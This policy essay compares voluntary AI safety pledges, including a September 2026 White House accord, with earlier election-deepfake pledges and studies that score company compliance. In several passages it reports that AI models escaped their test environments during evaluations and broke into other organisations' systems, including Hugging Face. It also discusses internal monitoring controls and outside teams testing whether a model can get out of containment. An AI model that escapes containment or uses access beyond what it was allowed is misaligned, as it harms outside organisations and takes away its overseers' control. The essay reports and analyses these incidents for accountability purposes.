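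In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would refuse to accept. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Outsiders can check whether a company published a framework and how exact its limits are, but they cannot tell whether the company would obey those limits until a model crosses one.

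### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page text, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The company signatories were chief executives Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

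The accord responded to a bad summer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects its wording to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments, in several cases into other organisations' systems. The fullest account of the terms, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), lists four "layers" that each company must put in place:

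1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and that stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

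The signed text gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

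These promises are better than most in the Munich accord because each has a deadline. But only the roadmap has to be announced, so the public may have to take the company's word on the team, the auditor and the internal standards.

The companies were also already taking some of the promised steps or had previously promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Reporters made the same observation about the Munich accord the day it launched.

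### The rules that stayed private

The September accord is public, but the government has not disclosed the details of a separate arrangement with AI companies. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers submit powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

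Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to discuss how the reviews would work. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. The framework was still unreleased on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked the administration how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

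Officials have a fair reason to keep the test questions private, since the reviews concern models' ability to attack computer systems and a published test could help an attacker or let a developer train for it. That reason doesn't cover the list of what companies agreed to do, and without that list outsiders can't check whether they did it. The Munich accord was vague, but the Brennan Center could at least score companies against its text.

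### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the 2023 promises in a similar way in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which they found by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

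The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points. Low scores are weak evidence of poor security, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some of the 11 also barely develop their own models, so the promise hardly suited them. But five companies found something they could safely publish, and Wang and colleagues argue that the others probably could too.

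Other indicators are easy to satisfy. For example, almost any company with a research blog could show that it "advances AI safety research". Taking the indicators' wording directly from the promises kept the scoring faithful, but it also carried over the promises' vagueness.

If each "partly met" rating counts as half, the Munich signatories score 53% on the Brennan Center's ratings, the same as Wang and colleagues' average. The match is a coincidence, since the companies, rubrics and methods differ. Both studies are weakened by treating silence as failure and not checking whether published claims are true. OpenAI, which publishes a great deal, came first or joint first in both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose.

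The scores also cannot show that the promises caused anything. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, but they were also mostly the largest developers, with safety staff already in place. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies changed because of it.

One of the eight promises, to develop ways to mark AI-made audio and pictures, overlaps with the election pledges. Outsiders have checked files for these marks on their own, but no comparable test exists for the promise to limit which employees can access a model's weights.

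### Six features of a pledge

The table sets the two main election pledges beside the two White House texts.

| Feature | Munich accord, 2024 | EU code, since 2022 | White House, 2023 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Mostly efforts, such as "seeking to detect" | 128 measures, many with figures, but none specific to AI-made content | Often vague | Clear on which bodies must exist, vague on the standards they apply |
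| Common reporting | None | Shared template, every six months for the largest services | None | Reports go to the company's own board |
| Outside checking | None | Yearly audits of the largest services since July 2025 | Outside testing of models, but not of compliance | An external auditor for each company |
| Penalty | None | Indirect, through the Digital Services Act | None | None |
| Cost of leaving | None | Companies must give reasons, and the law still applies | None | None stated |
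| End date | End of 2024 | None | When regulation covers the same issues | None stated |

The election pledges are good evidence that precise wording makes a promise testable. In January 2024 OpenAI said its image generator would decline requests for real people, and within weeks campaigners could check that it blocked every request they made for a picture of a candidate. Nobody could check a promise to be "working toward" something in the same way. The evidence that precise wording makes a promise last is much weaker, since OpenAI loosened its rule the following year.

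Under the 2026 accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. A firmer clause might have required each company to let an outside team try to get a model out of its test environment every three months, and to publish the number of attempts and successes.

The EU code's shared template let researchers compare four companies on one grid, whereas the Brennan Center had to score letters and Wang and colleagues had to search company websites. Common reporting therefore clearly helps outsiders assess companies. It is doubtful that it improves conduct, since most scores on that grid were middling or low and misleading content did not clearly fall after the code gained legal force. The template also failed where companies could leave out the total. A count of safety incidents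 would have the same defect if companies did not report how many tests could have produced one.

Of the six features, outside checking has the strongest evidence of changing what companies did. After unfavourable test results in 2026, Instagram labelled far more AI-made files and ChatGPT became much stricter about election fraud. These are only two cases, and the approaching midterms could also explain the timing.

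Nobody had invited or paid those testers, though. The auditors under the 2026 accord will work for the companies they examine, as platforms' auditors do under the Digital Services Act. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards. An auditor that starts in December could help to write better-informed standards, but it would later be judging its own advice.

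The threat of a penalty seems to have led companies to make narrow changes. TikTok tightened its election controls in Romania while the European Commission was investigating it, and Meta accepted binding commitments on its reporting forms. The only sanction in Australia's voluntary code is expulsion, which released X from its reporting duties. There is still little sign that penalties have made election fakes rarer.

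The White House pledges carry no penalty, but the government has abruptly used other powers over AI developers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, and the department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, reproduces a letter about the episode in which five Democratic senators accepted that the security concern might have been real but objected to the lack of published standards. Penalties like this give companies no particular reason to keep their pledges, because a company could keep every one and still lose a product for weeks, or break one and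 face no consequence.

The evidence that companies can easily leave voluntary commitments is fairly strong, because several have left or cut back. X left the EU code when nothing prevented it, and the remaining large platforms dropped almost a third of their measures just before auditors could check them. The 2026 accord states no procedure for leaving, but it has six prominent signatures beside the president's, so a company that withdrew would attract attention and perhaps anger the White House. That deterrent depends on the White House continuing to care about the accord.

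An end date matters mainly for accountability. Once the Munich steps lapsed, nobody could hold the signatories to them, though it is much less clear that their conduct got worse. A pledge with no end date also needs somebody who will keep asking about it. The 2023 White House promises run until regulation replaces them, and nobody has withdrawn them, but the administration that said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" left office in January 2025.

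### How a laboratory differs from a platform

Election pledges concern products that outsiders can see, so these lessons apply least to promises about what happens before release. Researchers can ask a released chatbot for dangerous instructions, much as the Brennan Center asked for fake memos, but they can't see whether a company monitors a model during training, how it uses models internally, or whether it detects an employee copying files. Most of what the public knows about the escapes of summer 2026 comes from the companies' own disclosures.

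This makes outside checking both more valuable and harder for AI safety. An auditor with real access could learn things that no number of upload tests would reveal. But if the auditor reports only to the board, the public would be in the same position as Reset Tech in Australia, which could not prove a failure rate because only Meta held the data.

There are also fewer companies to watch. The Munich accord had 27 signatories, many of them marginal to elections, while the 2026 accord has six, nearly all of them central to frontier AI. Trump expects this to help, telling reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have the expertise to spot a weak safety claim, but the election record gives little reason to think they would say so in public, since none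 of its cases began with one signatory reporting another.

A small group is also fragile. TikTok made some of its fact-checking promises in Europe conditional on its competitors doing the same, and an AI company has even more reason to do so if it believes caution will make it lose the lead. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said there was no second place in the AI race with China. Developers outside the group, such as Midjourney in 2024, matter too, because one careless company can cause harm that the others avoided.

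The election record suggests that companies kept easy measures, such as adding invisible watermarks, and relaxed those that made their products less appealing. If AI developers follow the same pattern, they will appoint auditors and committees but resist delaying a profitable model, which the Seoul commitments may require.

Developers can have a stronger legal incentive to keep safety pledges than election pledges. A fake recording of a candidate mostly hurts the candidate and the voters, but a model that breaks into another company's network exposes its developer to lawsuits. Anthropic warned in its share-offering prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The incentive is weaker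 for harms that would fall on society at large, or for a disaster so severe that the company would not survive to be sued.

Election pledges can also be tested sooner than safety pledges. Elections happen on known dates, and the fakes circulate where researchers can find them, whereas a safeguard against a rare catastrophe may go untested for years. If an election year without serious trouble from fakes is weak evidence that the Munich pledge worked, a few years without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence that a safety pledge worked.

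### A model held back and a warning missed

The best evidence that safety promises can bind companies is that OpenAI halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

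The decision required the company to give something up, unlike nearly everything in the election record. It also fits the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company can't contain, though Altman gave a more general reason for caution. He said the company had to make "very confident safety cases".

The four questions asked of the election pledges still apply. OpenAI reported that it acted, and outsiders can observe a halted rollout more easily than most safety measures. It is unknown whether the decision prevented any harm. Its cause is also uncertain, because the company was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face hack and its president was about to stand beside Trump at an event on AI safety. The September accord can't have been the cause, unless the negotiations had an effect. A company can also resume a halted rollout, so the decision is a weaker test of a promise than permanently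 losing customers to a rival.

The Hugging Face hack is evidence to the contrary. During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network without being instructed to. According to Duball, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier and had run expedited tests without appropriate security checks.

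It is hard to call this a broken pledge. In 2023 the companies promised to test models for cyber abilities and the capacity to act autonomously, but not to keep them contained during the tests. OpenAI was evaluating its models when they got out, and Anthropic's models also reached other organisations' systems from evaluation environments. A company could keep its promise to look for dangerous behaviour and still cause some through carelessness.

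The 2026 accord closes that gap with its clause on hacking and unintended access. In October the task force also demanded that developers report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Both changes came after the harm, much as the Munich accord followed the fake Biden call.

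### First step or substitute for law?

The dispute over these pledges is about what comes after them. The Biden administration presented the 2023 promises as a beginning, calling them "a critical step" in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* and saying it would develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. Zuckerberg also called the 2026 accord "a start", and its signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

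There are good arguments for voluntary agreements coming before law. Six companies can agree on auditors in weeks, while a statute can take years, and early practice shows lawmakers which requirements are workable. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Trump also argued that the models are too complex for outside regulators to come in and examine.

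Critics think pledges take the place of law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, said only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harms. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacks. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

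Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations told the Senate that the companies' voluntary transparency was "a step forward", but went only as far as the companies allowed. They asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. These are advocacy groups, and several exist largely to campaign for AI regulation. Their concern about the states is still specific and plausible, because Congress has already tried to override state AI laws, and a national accord could make a weak federal replacement look adequate.

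The administration's statements support the critics. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Political money adds to the suspicion. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A pledge that calmed the public could therefore reduce some of the pressure for a law.

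Several pledges became law in some form. The EU's disinformation code gained legal status seven years after its first version. The EU and California now require makers of AI tools to mark their output, which companies had promised in Washington in 2023. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks like those promised in Seoul. Duball reports that the class action against OpenAI already cites the act.

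The pledges probably weren't the main reason for these laws. The EU had proposed its AI Act before any of the companies signed at the White House, and the Commission had the power to legislate when it set up the disinformation code. Australia's regulator ran a similar process with its own code and asked for legal powers in 2021, but the bill to grant them failed in 2024. These few cases suggest, but don't prove, that a pledge leads to law where a legislature already intends to act, and otherwise remains the only rule.

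In 2023 AI companies promised to test their models and share information about risks, and President Biden's executive order that October made some reporting compulsory. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His June 2026 order set up a review that closely resembles the old requirement but is voluntary (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026)). American rules thus went from voluntary to partly compulsory and back within three years, which is a reason to prefer a statute to an executive order.

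Voluntary pledges can become weaker when they are made binding, as happened when platforms trimmed their measures before the EU code became enforceable. The 2026 accord has a related problem. If Congress wrote the accord's four layers into law unchanged, every developer would have to hire an auditor, but the auditor would check the developer against standards the developer had written itself.
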